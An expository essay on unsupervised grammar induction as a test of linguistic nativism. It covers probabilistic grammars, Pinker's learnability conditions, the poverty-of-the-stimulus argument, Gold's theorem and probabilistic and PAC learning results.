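# Unsupervised grammar induction as a test of claims about how children learn language

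## What grammar induction is and what it is asked to test

Grammar induction is the inference of a grammar, or of the phrase structure of sentences, from example sentences. Computer scientists have written programs for it since the early 1960s. Among the reasons for doing so, Klein and Manning (2002), in *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*, mention speeding up the annotation of large text collections, building better programs for predicting words, and an argument about how children learn language.

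Children acquire the grammar of their language within a few years, mainly by hearing other people talk. Linguistic nativism is the view that they could not do this without inborn biases specific to language. Researchers can test this claim with a computer program, because they control what it starts with and which sentences it receives. If a program without language-specific biases learns some part of English grammar from the sentences that children hear, then that part can be learned without such biases, even if children do rely on them. Clark and Lappin (2010) note in *Unsupervised Learning and Grammar Induction* that a program's success does not show that people learn in the same way, only that its method is a credible model of how they might. A failure is weaker evidence, since a different program might succeed on the same sentences.

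### Grammars, trees and probabilities

In the formal study of language, a string is any finite sequence of symbols, here words, and a language is a set of strings. Nobody can list all the sentences of English, because there is no longest one. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, notes that putting "he insists that" in front of any sentence yields another. A speaker's knowledge must therefore take some finite form, such as a grammar, which is a finite set of rules that generates all the sentences of the language and no other strings.

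Sentences are also made up of units that linguists call constituents. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", an example from Klein and Manning, "factory payrolls" is a constituent, and the single word "they" could replace it. "In September" and "fell in September" are also constituents, but "payrolls fell" is not, even though the two words are adjacent. A tree diagram shows how constituents nest. Book and song titles are nearly always constituents, but *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) opens with six exceptions collected by the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, including *Because the Night*.

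A context-free grammar builds such trees with rules that replace one category by a sequence of categories or words, wherever that category occurs. A probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, attaches a probability to each rule, and the probabilities of all the rules for one category add up to 1. Here is a toy PCFG for the payrolls sentence, with invented numbers:

| Category | Can become (probability) |
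|---|---|
| Sentence | NounPhrase VerbPhrase (1.0) |
| NounPhrase | Noun Noun (0.4), Noun (0.6) |
| VerbPhrase | Verb PrepPhrase (0.3), Verb (0.7) |
| PrepPhrase | Preposition Noun (1.0) |
| Noun | factory (0.2), payrolls (0.3), September (0.5) |
| Verb | fell (1.0) |
| Preposition | in (1.0) |

The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. For "factory payrolls fell in September", multiplying the rule probabilities below 1 gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0036. If a sentence has several possible trees, its probability is the sum of theirs. The grammar gives "fell factory in" a probability of zero, but it gives "September factory fell in payrolls" the same 0.0036 as the sensible sentence, because the probability of each noun does not depend on the others. Such a grammar is called "context-free" because its rules apply regardless of the surrounding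 words. Clark (2017), in *Computational Learning of Syntax*, calls context-free grammars clearly inadequate for human language in several respects, but they capture nesting and are simple enough to prove theorems about.

### Learning with and without annotation

A treebank is a corpus whose sentences linguists have annotated with trees. Finding the probabilities of a PCFG from a treebank is mostly counting. If the annotators marked 1,000 noun phrases and 400 of them consist of two nouns, the rule "NounPhrase becomes Noun Noun" gets a probability of 0.4. This is supervised learning, because the training examples contain the answers. In unsupervised learning, the program receives the sentences without the trees. It has to find the categories, rules and probabilities together, and researchers use the treebank only afterwards, to compare the program's trees with the linguists'. No child receives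 a treebank, so only unsupervised learning bears on the argument about children.

"Unsupervised" covers more than one kind of input. Some programs work on raw text, but many work on part-of-speech tags, which are labels for word classes. They receive the payrolls sentence as noun, plural noun, past-tense verb, preposition, noun. Klein and Manning used the treebank's own tags in most of their experiments. A program given these tags does not have to discover that "fell" is a verb, because an annotator has already labeled it. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about children, who have to work out the word classes as well. Klein and Manning's program performed somewhat worse when they ran it on word classes that another program had derived from the distribution of words.

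Whatever the input, the sentences alone never single out one grammar. Pinker illustrates this with a learner who has heard one sentence, "the dog barks". The language could consist of all three-word strings, or of all sequences of article, noun and verb. It could be English. It could also be that one sentence plus everything in the *New York Times* of July 4, 1976. More sentences rule out some candidates, but infinitely many remain after any finite number. A learner that settles on one of them must have some preference that did not come from those sentences, and the name for it is inductive bias. One way to write it down is Bayes's rule, here in the form that Clark and Lappin give:

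P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H)

H is a hypothesized grammar, and D is the data. P(D|H) measures how probable the grammar makes the observed sentences. The bias is in P(H), the probability the learner gives the grammar before seeing any of those sentences. Clark and Lappin mention a learner whose P(H) is higher for grammars with fewer rules and categories, a preference for simplicity that would suit many subjects besides language.

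All sides in the debate accept that children have inductive biases, but they disagree about whether any are both innate and specific to language. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, Pearl (2021) warns against the common mistake of assuming that a bias is innate because a child has it before learning a given rule. The child may have learned the bias from earlier experience.

### Explicit grammars and language models

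Some programs in this research produce an explicit grammar, like the toy one above, or produce trees for sentences without writing down any rules. A linguist can check whether the program treated "in September" as a constituent.

Language models, by contrast, learn to predict words in text, and their predictions can be used to compute a probability for any sentence. Most current ones are neural networks, which consist of many numbers adjusted during training and contain no written rules. To test whether such a model has learned a rule of grammar, researchers compare the probabilities it gives to a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is grammatical. One such pair is "the payrolls of the factory have fallen" and "the payrolls of the factory has fallen". A model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun, "factory", would give the second sentence the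 higher probability. Researchers test many pairs because a single one proves little.

Grammar induction models and neural language models overlap, since a PCFG also assigns probabilities to sentences and could be used to predict words. But a neural language model has no grammar that anyone can read, so researchers have to infer its knowledge of syntax from its behaviour, much as they do with a child.

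Work on explicit grammars came first, and for decades it went badly. Lamb's *On the Mechanization of Syntactic Analysis* (1961) proposed to find phrases by looking for words with few different neighbours. In 5,000 items of text by Winston Churchill, "Adolf" occurs five times, always before the same word. The program ran only as far as its first word class, which consisted of "united" and "mrs". In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, for some quite simple classes of languages, no learner can be sure of identifying every language in the class from grammatical sentences alone. Johnson (2004) observes that people often take this theorem for a mathematical form of the nativist argument. Carroll and Charniak's *Two Experiments on Learning Probabilistic Dependency Grammars from Corpora* (1992) tried to recover a small artificial grammar from strings of tags that the grammar had generated. From 300 random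 starting points, their program reached 300 different grammars, all wrong, and they described the results as "uniformly awful". It found the right grammar only after they told it which categories could not appear inside certain others. Klein and Manning later blamed the random starting points for part of this failure. Their own program of 2002 was part of a revival after 2000, when unsupervised programs began to find a good share of the constituents in real sentences. Since the late 2010s much of the work has turned to neural language models.

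### Four kinds of evidence

Arguments about what a learner could work out depend on what counts as evidence. Pearl and Mis (2016), in *The role of indirect positive evidence in syntactic acquisition*, distinguish positive evidence, which concerns what occurs in the language, from negative evidence, which concerns what does not. They also distinguish direct evidence, which settles whether the construction in question is grammatical, from indirect evidence, which requires the learner to infer whether it is. Their example is the English word "one" when it stands in for an earlier phrase.

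A child who hears "Jack has a red cup but he wants another one" has direct positive evidence that this use of "one" is grammatical. Direct negative evidence would be an adult explaining that nobody says "Jack drank from the edge of the cup and Lily from the one of the bowl". The evidence is indirect and negative if the child instead notices that strings like "the one of the bowl" never turn up and concludes that they are ungrammatical. Indirect positive evidence comes from sentences that do not contain "one". For example, "Jack has a red cup and Lily wants it" shows how another pronoun, "it", gets its meaning from an earlier phrase, and a child might apply that to "one".

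Direct negative evidence seems to play little part in childhood. Pinker cites studies in which parents seldom corrected their children's grammar and the children took little notice of the corrections they got. Adults do often repeat a child's faulty sentence correctly. Pearl imagines a child who says "I saw this penguin did what" and an adult who answers "Right, you saw what this penguin did". This evidence is indirect, because the child has to realise that the reply is a correction and not just another way of saying the same thing.

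A program that learns from ordinary text receives only positive evidence, but if it uses probabilities, it can also learn from which strings are absent. Carroll and Charniak explain that when a rule generates strings that never occur, it gives them some of the probability that could have gone to sentences that do occur. Dropping the rule can therefore help a program make its corpus as probable as possible. This is a form of indirect negative evidence, which Gold's learners could not use because they had no probabilities.

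### Pinker's six conditions

In 1979 Pinker set out six conditions that a theory of how children learn language has to meet. They apply just as well to a program offered as a model of the child.

The Learnability Condition requires mechanisms "powerful enough to acquire a natural language". A program meets it if it learns a grammar that covers the language, including sentences the program has never encountered, and excludes the strings that speakers reject. Finding most of the constituents in a set of short sentences is progress but falls well short of this.

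The Equipotentiality Condition requires that the mechanisms not be tailored to one particular language. Pinker's example of a violation is a theory that gives the child an innate grammar of English. For a program, this means that the same code, with the same settings, should work on Japanese or Turkish as well as on English. Violations can be easy to miss. Klein and Manning report that a procedure that learns nothing and groups every sentence from the right scores 60 out of 100 against the treebank on English sentences of up to ten words, while grouping from the left scores 13. The higher score reflects a fact about English, so a programmer who builds in a preference for right-hand grouping has given the program that fact instead of having it learn it.

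The Time Condition requires a learning method to finish in the time children take, which Pinker puts at about three years for the basics. Pinker concedes that computing time does not convert simply into brain time, but some methods are too slow under any conversion. One improved search program of the 1970s needed several minutes on an IBM 360 to infer a grammar with two words and two categories. Pinker estimates that natural languages need between 10 and 100 categories, and the number of possible grammars rises steeply with each added category.

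Under the Input Condition, a learner may not rely on kinds or amounts of information that children do not get. A program fails the condition if it trains on far more words than a child hears, or if it uses part-of-speech tags or lists of ungrammatical strings. But children also have information that most programs lack. Carroll and Charniak remark that a child's grasp of meaning presumably helps the child choose between grammars, and their program had no information about meaning.

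The Developmental Condition says that the theory should predict intermediate stages that agree with what psychologists observe in children, so a program has to be examined during its training as well as at the end. Pinker notes that children appear to add and revise rules one at a time, whereas the learners in the early theorems replace one whole grammar with another. Matching children's behaviour at a given age also does not establish what knowledge produces it. Pearl and Mis built a model that reproduced where eighteen-month-olds look when they hear "another one", but the model's understanding of "one" differed from an adult's.

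Finally, under the Cognitive Condition, the mechanisms should not be "wildly inconsistent" with what is known about children's perception, concepts, memory and attention. A program that stores every sentence and goes back over the whole collection many times relies on memory that no child has.

Pinker found in 1979 that no theory satisfied all six conditions, or even tried to. Psychologists had worked mostly on input, development and cognition, and their accounts of how children learn a grammar at all were vague. Pinker argued for starting with learnability because it is easy to see when a theory fails that condition. Children's early speech, by contrast, is compatible with many theories, because memory, motivation and social skills develop at the same time as grammar. The risk of starting with learnability is that it is easy to achieve when the other conditions are set aside. Gold's learners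 could identify very large classes of languages if someone also told them which strings were ungrammatical, but Pinker counts giving them that information as a flagrant violation of the Input Condition.

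## The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Pinker's Learnability Condition and Input Condition are hard to meet together, and the best-known argument for linguistic nativism is that a learner without inborn knowledge of language could not meet both. The linguist Noam Chomsky named this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus in 1980. The "stimulus" is the language that children hear, and it is "poor" if it contains too little information to single out the grammar they acquire. In *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lasnik and Lidz (2016) say that people's experience "far underdetermines" their knowledge, so their biology must be responsible for much of it.

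*Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski, Yankama and Chomsky, 2011) illustrates the reasoning with bees. A bee that has found food dances to show other bees which way to fly relative to the sun. Dyer and Dickinson let novice bees forage only on a few sunny late afternoons, when the sun stood in the direction of the food. On a heavily overcast morning, the same bees flew to the food and then danced to send others away from the sun. This was the right direction, because the morning sun is on the opposite side of the sky from the afternoon sun, but these bees had never seen it there. The experimenters knew what the bees had experienced because they had arranged it. Nobody can do this with children learning language, so people can dispute both what the children have heard and what they come to know.

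### Whole languages and single rules

In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) complained that many writers invoked the argument but nobody stated it. They counted thirteen claims that writers combined in various ways to conclude that knowledge of language is innate. These include the claims that children learn fast, that the speech around them contains errors, and that nobody rewards them for their progress.

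Clark and Lappin (2010), in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, do state it, although they reject it. Their version is about whole languages. It refers to the primary linguistic data, which is the language a child hears while acquiring it, and to domain-general methods, which also serve for learning things other than language. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Children learn language either by domain-general methods or by methods with strong language-specific biases, which encode the form of a possible grammar.
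2. No domain-general method could learn a natural language from the primary linguistic data.
3. Children do learn natural languages from the primary linguistic data.
4. Therefore, children use methods with strong language-specific biases.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the fourth.

The version of the argument that Pullum and Scholz consider the strongest concerns one rule at a time. If children learn from data alone, they cannot learn a rule for which they lack the crucial evidence. But they do learn such rules, so they must have inborn information about language. To show that this holds for a particular rule, a linguist has to describe the rule exactly, identify the sentences that would reveal it, argue that nobody could learn it from data without those sentences, show that children do not hear them, and show that children come to know the rule anyway.

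Pullum and Scholz illustrate the argument with a deliberately silly example. The phrase "by and large" has a structure unlike any other English phrase, so nobody could infer from the rest of English that it is grammatical. If someone who had never heard it accepted "By and large, things are fine" and rejected "by and small", that would be a perfect instance of the argument. Nativists claim that some real rules are like this. Pullum and Scholz examined the four best candidates they knew of and concluded that none held up, in some cases because they could find the supposedly missing sentences. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that finding some of these sentences does not show that children hear enough of them.

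Pearl gives a version of the argument with a more modest conclusion. The data fit several hypotheses, and children settle on the right one anyway, so they must have some prior knowledge or ability. This conclusion is hard to deny, but it does not establish linguistic nativism, since what children bring might be learned, or inborn but not specific to language.

The most recent version draws a stronger conclusion from a weaker premise. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) restate the argument in order to test it. In their version, "it is not obvious how" a purely domain-general method could pick out the right hypothesis, and therefore learners must have linguistic biases. But such a method could exist without being obvious, so the conclusion needs the stronger premise in Clark and Lappin's version,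 that no such method exists.

### Between general learning and inborn grammar

The two options in the first step leave out several other positions. Clark and Lappin propose that children use domain-general methods together with comparatively weak language-specific biases, which fits neither option. Pullum and Scholz accept a similar two-way choice only for the sake of argument, and note that the philosopher Stephen Stich had described several positions in between.

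Berwick and colleagues also go beyond a two-way choice, listing four factors that interact in any child's development: inborn factors specific to language, more general inborn factors, experience, and natural law. Their example of natural law is the physics that makes dividing cells form spheres rather than rectangular prisms. Some properties of grammar might similarly follow from what is efficient to compute, in which case children would neither learn them nor inherit them as facts about language.

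Widening the second option to include any language-specific bias can repair the first step, but it also weakens the conclusion, which no longer implies that the biases are strong or that they encode the form of a grammar. Many nativists would be content with this. Pearl points out that a single piece of inborn knowledge specific to language is enough to make linguistic nativism true. Clark and Lappin's weak biases would meet that standard if they turned out to be inborn and useful only for language. Clark and Lappin leave open how far these biases are domain-general.

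Clark and Lappin also argue that a learner's biases need not "encode" the form of a grammar, because its design can limit which languages it learns without containing any description of them. For example, a program that only memorises the sentences it receives can learn only finite languages, but it contains no statement that languages are finite. So even if children could learn only a narrow range of languages, it would not follow that they are born with a specification of that range.

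### Has anyone shown that general methods fail?

The second step is a claim about every possible domain-general method, including those nobody has thought of. Testing methods one by one cannot establish it, so some nativists have turned to mathematics. In 1999 the linguist Kenneth Wexler wrote that without serious constraints on human grammar, "no possible learning mechanism" could learn it. He was apparently relying on Gold's theorem, but Clark and Lappin think the theorem's assumptions are a poor match for a child's situation.

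Another approach is to assume a particular theory of grammar and argue that nobody could learn grammars of that kind from the primary linguistic data. Clark and Lappin object that this shows nothing about languages unless the theory is the best available description of them, and linguists do not yet have an adequate grammar of even one language. If a type of grammar proves unlearnable, children may be acquiring some other type.

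A theory of learning that allows the learner too much information or time makes almost anything learnable. Clark and Lappin say a theory that makes learning a language impossible must be false, because children succeed. A nativist can agree but answer that the theory is false because it leaves out the inborn knowledge. The impossibility result does not show which of its assumptions to give up.

The version about single rules seems easier to defend, because it requires only that children need certain sentences to learn one rule. But a child may be able to learn the rule from indirect evidence. Researchers can investigate this by removing the supposedly crucial sentences from a program's training text and checking whether it still learns the rule.

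### What a program's success or failure shows

The second step is a claim about all domain-general methods, so one counterexample would refute it. That counterexample would be a domain-general program that learns a language from the kind and amount of input that children receive, though whether a given program is domain-general is disputed. A program that learns only one rule this way would not refute the claim about whole languages, but it would show that the rule cannot serve as an example of something unlearnable.

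This leaves the empiricists, as opponents of linguistic nativism often call themselves, with much more to do than the nativists. Pearl notes that empiricists have to account for every case in which children go beyond their data, whereas nativists need only one case of inborn linguistic knowledge. If the second step is false, the argument fails, but children might still have inborn grammatical knowledge, even though they could have learned their language without it. Clark and Lappin think nativists would then need evidence from psychology or brain development to support the claim that children have such knowledge.

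When a program fails, by contrast, the only immediate conclusion is that this program failed. Pearl's own work on English word stress (which syllables speakers emphasise in words such as "elephant") shows how hard it is to conclude more. Pearl built simulated learners with some of children's limitations, and none learned the correct system from realistic English data. Pearl then found that even an ideal learner, which can extract everything the data contain, would fail, because other systems under consideration fitted the data better than the correct one.

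This result applies to one combination of candidate systems, data and biases, so it does not prove that the stimulus is poor. In later work, Pearl and colleagues found that the data became far more suitable if the learner concentrated on the part that seemed most reliable. An ideal learner's failure is still more informative than an ordinary program's, since better memory or processing would not help. Children might be unable to do what an ideal learner does, so its success is less informative than an ordinary program's.

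Yang and colleagues' results are harder to classify as success or failure. The team trained neural language models and simpler statistical ones on between 10 and 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech in the smaller collections, and tested the models on four parts of English grammar that nativists often cite. The neural models did better than chance after only 10 million words, but they improved less efficiently than children do as the amount of text grew. This comparison is rough because the children took different tests. The team also added three biases to models, two linguistic and one domain-general. These improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four cases.

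Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to such generalizations, but that learning as efficiently as a child requires biases other than those they tried. The first conclusion is better supported, although a model can do better than chance without knowing the rule. The second is inferred from the models' failure to learn as efficiently as children. That failure shows that the models lack something children have, but not whether it is specific to language.

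### What children end up knowing

The argument depends on exactly what children learn. Pullum and Scholz discuss a 1986 study in which Peter Gordon asked children aged three to six what they would call someone who eats various things. The children produced "mice-eater" but not "rats-eater". Gordon concluded that they knew irregular plurals can come first in a compound but regular ones cannot. The evidence for this rule seemed too rare to learn from. A million-word collection of texts contained only 3 compounds with the plural of "mouse", "man", "tooth", "foot" or "goose", compared with 153 with the singular.

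Pullum and Scholz mainly object that English has no such rule. "Forms-reader" and "securities-dealer" are ordinary compounds with regular plurals. They also suspect that the children said "mice-eater" partly because they had practised on "rice-eater" a few minutes earlier. If the children had a real preference, it would still need an explanation, but it would not show children learning a rule of English without evidence.

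Sometimes linguists agree on the facts but disagree about the rule behind them. Standard English does not allow "Who did they think that was available?", although "that" is optional in many similar sentences. The linguist Liliane Haegeman argued that only negative evidence could stop a child from treating it as optional everywhere. Pullum and Scholz answer that children may learn separately which patterns can follow "that". Such children would never form the overly general rule, so they would not need evidence against it.

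Geoffrey Sampson raises a more basic difficulty by asking how the linguist knows that the rule is a fact about English. If the linguist learned it from English sentences, the evidence exists, and a child could in principle have used it. If the linguist knows it as a native speaker, and takes this knowledge to be partly inborn, the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Pullum and Scholz respond by weakening the claim. The evidence may exist but be so rare that a typical child would never come across enough of it, even though a linguist can find it by searching. How often children hear the relevant sentences then becomes an empirical question, and they think it is up to nativists to answer it.

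### Which meanings a sentence can have

Berwick and colleagues think much of this debate is about the wrong kind of knowledge. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It cannot mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?", although that is also a sensible question. English speakers know this, though nobody has told them.

Some of their other examples are statements. In "Darcy is easy to please", other people please Darcy, while in "Darcy is eager to please", Darcy does the pleasing. "Bingley is ready to please" can be understood either way. "The senator called the donor from Texas" can mean that the donor was from Texas or that the call was made from there, but not that the senator was from Texas. So a speaker knows which meanings a string of words can have.

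Berwick and colleagues therefore describe language acquisition as acquiring a procedure that pairs strings with structures and meanings, without producing meanings that speakers reject. A string with no meaning is a special case. Some ungrammatical strings have a definite meaning. For example, people understand "The child seems sleeping" as "The child seems to be sleeping", not as "The child seems sleepy". An adequate explanation has to yield the right structures and meanings for an unlimited number of sentences, and account for why similar restrictions appear in other languages, including German and Irish.

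By this standard, a program that only separates grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones does not do enough. Clark and Eyraud's program, one of those that Berwick and colleagues criticise, treats two strings as interchangeable everywhere if they are interchangeable in one sentence. Given "eagles eat" and "eagles eat apples", it would treat "eat" and "eat apples" as interchangeable, and so accept the ungrammatical "eagles eat apples apples". It therefore fails even to separate the strings correctly, and it does not try to assign meanings to them.

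Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) showed that a Bayesian learner given child-directed speech would prefer a grammar with nested phrases to the simpler alternatives they considered. Berwick and colleagues welcome this result, but point out that a grammar can build nested phrases and still have rules that ignore them, such as a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front of the sentence. A learner could therefore discover that sentences have nested phrases without learning which operations on those phrases the language allows.

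Berwick and colleagues try to keep the inborn part of their own proposal as small as possible. Its core is a single operation, "merge", which joins two items into a unit and can apply again to the result. If one item is already part of the other, the new unit contains it twice, as in "can eagles that fly can eat". Speakers pronounce the first "can" and interpret the second, next to "eat". But to rule out the wrong meaning, Berwick and colleagues have to add two principles. The fronted verb must be the one closest to the start of the sentence in the tree, and it cannot come from inside a relative clause attached to the subject. They suspect that these principles are inborn and specific to language, but they leave the question largely open and allow that efficient computation may play a part. The paper is more successful at describing what children have to acquire than at showing how much of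 it is inborn.

One empiricist reply is that nativists build their own theory into their description of what children must learn. Clark and Lappin make this complaint about an earlier paper by Berwick and Chomsky, and Perfors and colleagues doubt that rules for moving words are the right way to describe what people know. The objection is reasonable when applied to Merge, but it doesn't apply to the examples. "Darcy is easy to please" means that it is easy to please Darcy, not that Darcy easily pleases others, whether or not speakers use movement rules.

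A better reply is that general methods may be able to learn structures that support meanings. Clark and Lappin describe a type of grammar that a learner can build from the contexts in which strings occur. Such a grammar can give an ambiguous sentence several structures, each with its own interpretation. Clark and Lappin concede that most of the empirical support is still missing. The proof that such grammars are learnable also assumes that the learner can ask whether a sentence is grammatical, which they treat as a stand-in for indirect negative evidence. It must still be shown that these grammars give a sentence only the right structures.

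Empiricists can also point out that a program that fails to learn meanings from text had less to work with than a child, who often has some idea of what the speaker means. Berwick and colleagues concede that their opponents may still criticize them for overstating what speakers know or underestimating general learning.

Tests on strings can sometimes reveal something about meaning. Yang and colleagues, for example, compare "The boy said the girl likes herself" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The second is ungrammatical because "himself" cannot refer to the boy here, so a model that assigns it a lower probability may have learned a restriction on meaning. But a model that only matched the pronoun to the nearest noun would also get this pair right.

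## What can be proved about learning from example sentences

A proof can cover every possible learner, which is why some nativists turned to mathematics. But a proof needs an exact definition of learning, and small changes to the definition can reverse the result. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) says that a definition must specify the learner's environment, the guesses the learner can make, and the standard of success.

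### Identification in the limit

In 1967, Gold defined successful learning as identification in the limit. A teacher picks a language from a class of languages and presents its sentences one at a time, forever. The teacher may choose any order and may repeat sentences, but every sentence of the language must appear at least once, and no ungrammatical string may appear. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language the teacher picked. The learner identifies the language if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It does not have to know when it has reached that point. A class is learnable if a single learner can identify every language in it from every possible presentation.

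Only classes of languages can be hard to learn in this sense. Any single language, however complex, is trivially learnable, because a learner that always guesses that language is always right. Johnson points out that several of Gold's critics missed this, including Elman and colleagues, who took Gold to have shown that relative clauses may make a language unlearnable.

Clark and Lappin set out four of Gold's results:

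- **All finite languages: learnable.** The learner guesses that the language consists of exactly the sentences it has heard. Once they have all appeared, the guess is right and stays right.
- **Any finite list of languages: learnable.** The learner puts each language ahead of any larger ones that contain it, and guesses the first language on the list that contains everything heard so far.
- **All finite languages plus at least one infinite language: not learnable.** The context-free languages form such a class. So do the simpler regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.
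- **Much larger classes, if the teacher also presents every ungrammatical string and labels it as such: learnable.** These classes probably include every human language.

The labels can rule out a grammar that allows ungrammatical sentences. Suppose that each sentence of a language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A grammar that allows any number of a's followed by any number of b's fits every positive example, but a learner who is told that "aab" is ungrammatical can reject that grammar.

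### The adversary's strategy

The proof of the negative result uses a teacher who wants the learner to fail. Take the sentences "it rained", "it rained and rained", "it rained and rained and rained" and so on, and call them s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The class contains every finite set of these sentences, and also the infinite language that contains them all. Suppose that some learner can identify every language in this class. The adversary, who knows how the learner works, proceeds as follows:

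1. Present s₁ over and over until the learner guesses the language {s₁}. This must happen eventually, because s₁ repeated for ever is a legitimate presentation of {s₁}.
2. Present s₂ over and over until the learner guesses {s₁, s₂}. This must happen too, because s₁ also belongs to that language, so the whole sequence so far is the start of a legitimate presentation of it.
3. Continue with s₃, then s₄, and so on for ever.

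Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, so this sequence is a valid presentation of it. But the learner keeps changing its guess from one finite language to the next and never settles on the infinite one, so it cannot identify the whole class. A learner that guesses the infinite language early and never changes its guess also fails, because the adversary can keep repeating the current sentence, which makes the true language finite.

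Johnson shows that the proof needs only an infinite chain of languages, each containing the one before, and a further language that contains exactly the sentences found in the chain's languages. The languages in the chain need not be finite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give an example with integers in place of sentences. The chain is "all integers from −1 upwards", "all integers from −2 upwards" and so on, and the further language is "all integers".

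Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which classes are learnable. Each language in the class must have a finite set of telltale sentences, and no smaller language in the class that lies inside it may contain the whole set. The infinite "rained" language has no such set, because any finite set of its sentences is itself a language in the class.

The theorem covers every learner, whatever its memory or biases. Johnson considers a learner that prefers the smaller of two languages if 1,000 sentences go by without one found only in the larger language. The adversary can hold such sentences back for longer.

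### From the theorem to nativism

The nativist argument based on Gold's theorem assumes that general learning methods place no real limits on what a language can be. A child who relied only on such methods would face a class of languages containing one of these chains, without anyone labeling ungrammatical strings, and so could not learn a language. Since children do learn language, the argument concludes that they must be born with limits on the languages they consider.

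Johnson's main objection is that the argument uses "learn" in two senses. Almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, comes to speak something close enough to the local language within a few years. Gold's standard is stricter in demanding exact success on every presentation, including those designed to prevent learning, but more lenient in allowing the learner any amount of time. A child, by one estimate that Johnson cites, needs about 4.28 million sentences. A class of languages can therefore meet either standard without meeting the other. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that has not mattered to people who make calculators.

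Gold himself raised this possibility, suggesting that there may be "an a priori restriction" on which presentations can occur (quoted in Potashnik 2023, *Greedy Grammar Induction with Indirect Negative Evidence*).

The other gap is that nothing shows that the possible human languages include every finite list of sentences, or any other chain of the kind the proof needs. Some linguists went further and concluded that there can be only finitely many possible human grammars. This conclusion supported the theory of principles and parameters, in which a child sets a fixed number of inborn switches. Clark and Lappin reply that infinite classes of infinite languages can also be learnable. A simple example is a class in which no two languages share a sentence, so one sentence is enough to identify the language.

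A nativist can answer that nativism proposes exactly such a restricted class. Gold's theorem does show that a learner given only positive examples, presented by an adversary, cannot learn every class of languages. But his model does not represent innateness, so the theorem cannot show whether a restriction is inborn or whether it is specific to language.

### Sentences drawn at random

Gold's learners can infer nothing from a sentence's absence, because the adversary can delay any sentence indefinitely. Absence does become evidence if a probabilistic grammar generates the sentences independently at random. In 1969 James Horning proved that, under this condition, a learner can identify PCFGs from positive examples alone. Clark notes that later work, including a 2007 paper by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, extended this result to essentially all possible grammars.

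Clark and Lappin give an example of how the absence of a sentence type becomes indirect negative evidence. A learner has heard three types of sentence. One grammar allows only these and gives each a probability of 1/3. Another allows two more types and gives each of the five a probability of 1/5. After n sentences, the data are (5/3)ⁿ times as probable under the smaller grammar. For 20 sentences that is a factor of about 27,000, although nobody has told the learner that the two missing types are ungrammatical.

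A learner that chose a grammar only by how probable it made the data would choose one that simply lists the sentences heard so far. The learner therefore also needs a preference for simpler grammars, such as the prior P(H) in Bayes's rule. Combining the two criteria favours a grammar that generalizes, but not too far.

The positive results require the probabilities of the example sentences to depend on the grammar in a suitable way. In 1988 Angluin showed that if the learner has to succeed whatever the probabilities are, Gold's negative results return, because an adversary can choose the probabilities of the sentences instead of their order. Clark finds the assumption reasonable, since the sentences that children hear come from people who speak the language.

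Treating sentences as independent is less realistic, since people say "good morning" and "good night" at different times of day. Clark and Lappin think such effects even out over large amounts of speech. A harder problem is that people sometimes produce ungrammatical strings, and in an infinite language all but finitely many grammatical sentences are less probable than any given one of these mistakes. A learner therefore cannot separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings by rejecting everything below some probability.

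The proofs also leave out how much computation the learner needs. Horning's learner goes through a list of candidate grammars, an approach Potashnik calls "hopelessly intractable" because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with sentence length. If every branch splits in two, a sentence of 5 words has 14 possible trees, one of 10 words has 4,862, and one of 20 words has almost 1.8 billion. Each set of trees is compatible with many sets of rules. Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner takes account of every computable way of generating the data, which no actual program can do exactly.

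So positive examples can contain enough information to single out a grammar, at least if there are enough of them. This undercuts the claim that language is unlearnable in principle without negative evidence. It does not show that the speech a child hears in a few years is enough, or that a child's brain could do the computation.

### Approximate learning and secret codes

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning, known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, that limits both data and computing time. The learner receives random strings, each labeled as belonging to the language or not, and then has to label new strings from the same source. Given an acceptable error rate ε and an acceptable risk of failure δ, say 5% and 1%, the learner must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a hypothesis that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new strings. It must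 achieve this for every language in the class and every probability distribution over strings. In the efficient version, the number of examples and the computing time may grow only as a polynomial, such as a square or cube, of 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

PAC learning's tolerance for small errors suits language learning, since no two adults have exactly the same grammar, but the rest of the model suits it less well. Children hear sentences without labels, and Clark and Lappin think that children get most of their information from how often different sentences occur. PAC learners have to succeed under any distribution, so they can learn nothing about the language from the frequencies and have to rely entirely on the labels.

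Ignoring computing time, a class of languages is PAC learnable only if its "VC dimension" is finite. This is the largest number of strings that languages in the class can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. The VC dimension is infinite for the class of all context-sensitive languages, but finite for those with grammars below a given size. Clark and Lappin argue that this does not mean children must be born knowing a maximum grammar size, because a learner can start with small grammars and consider larger ones as more data come in.

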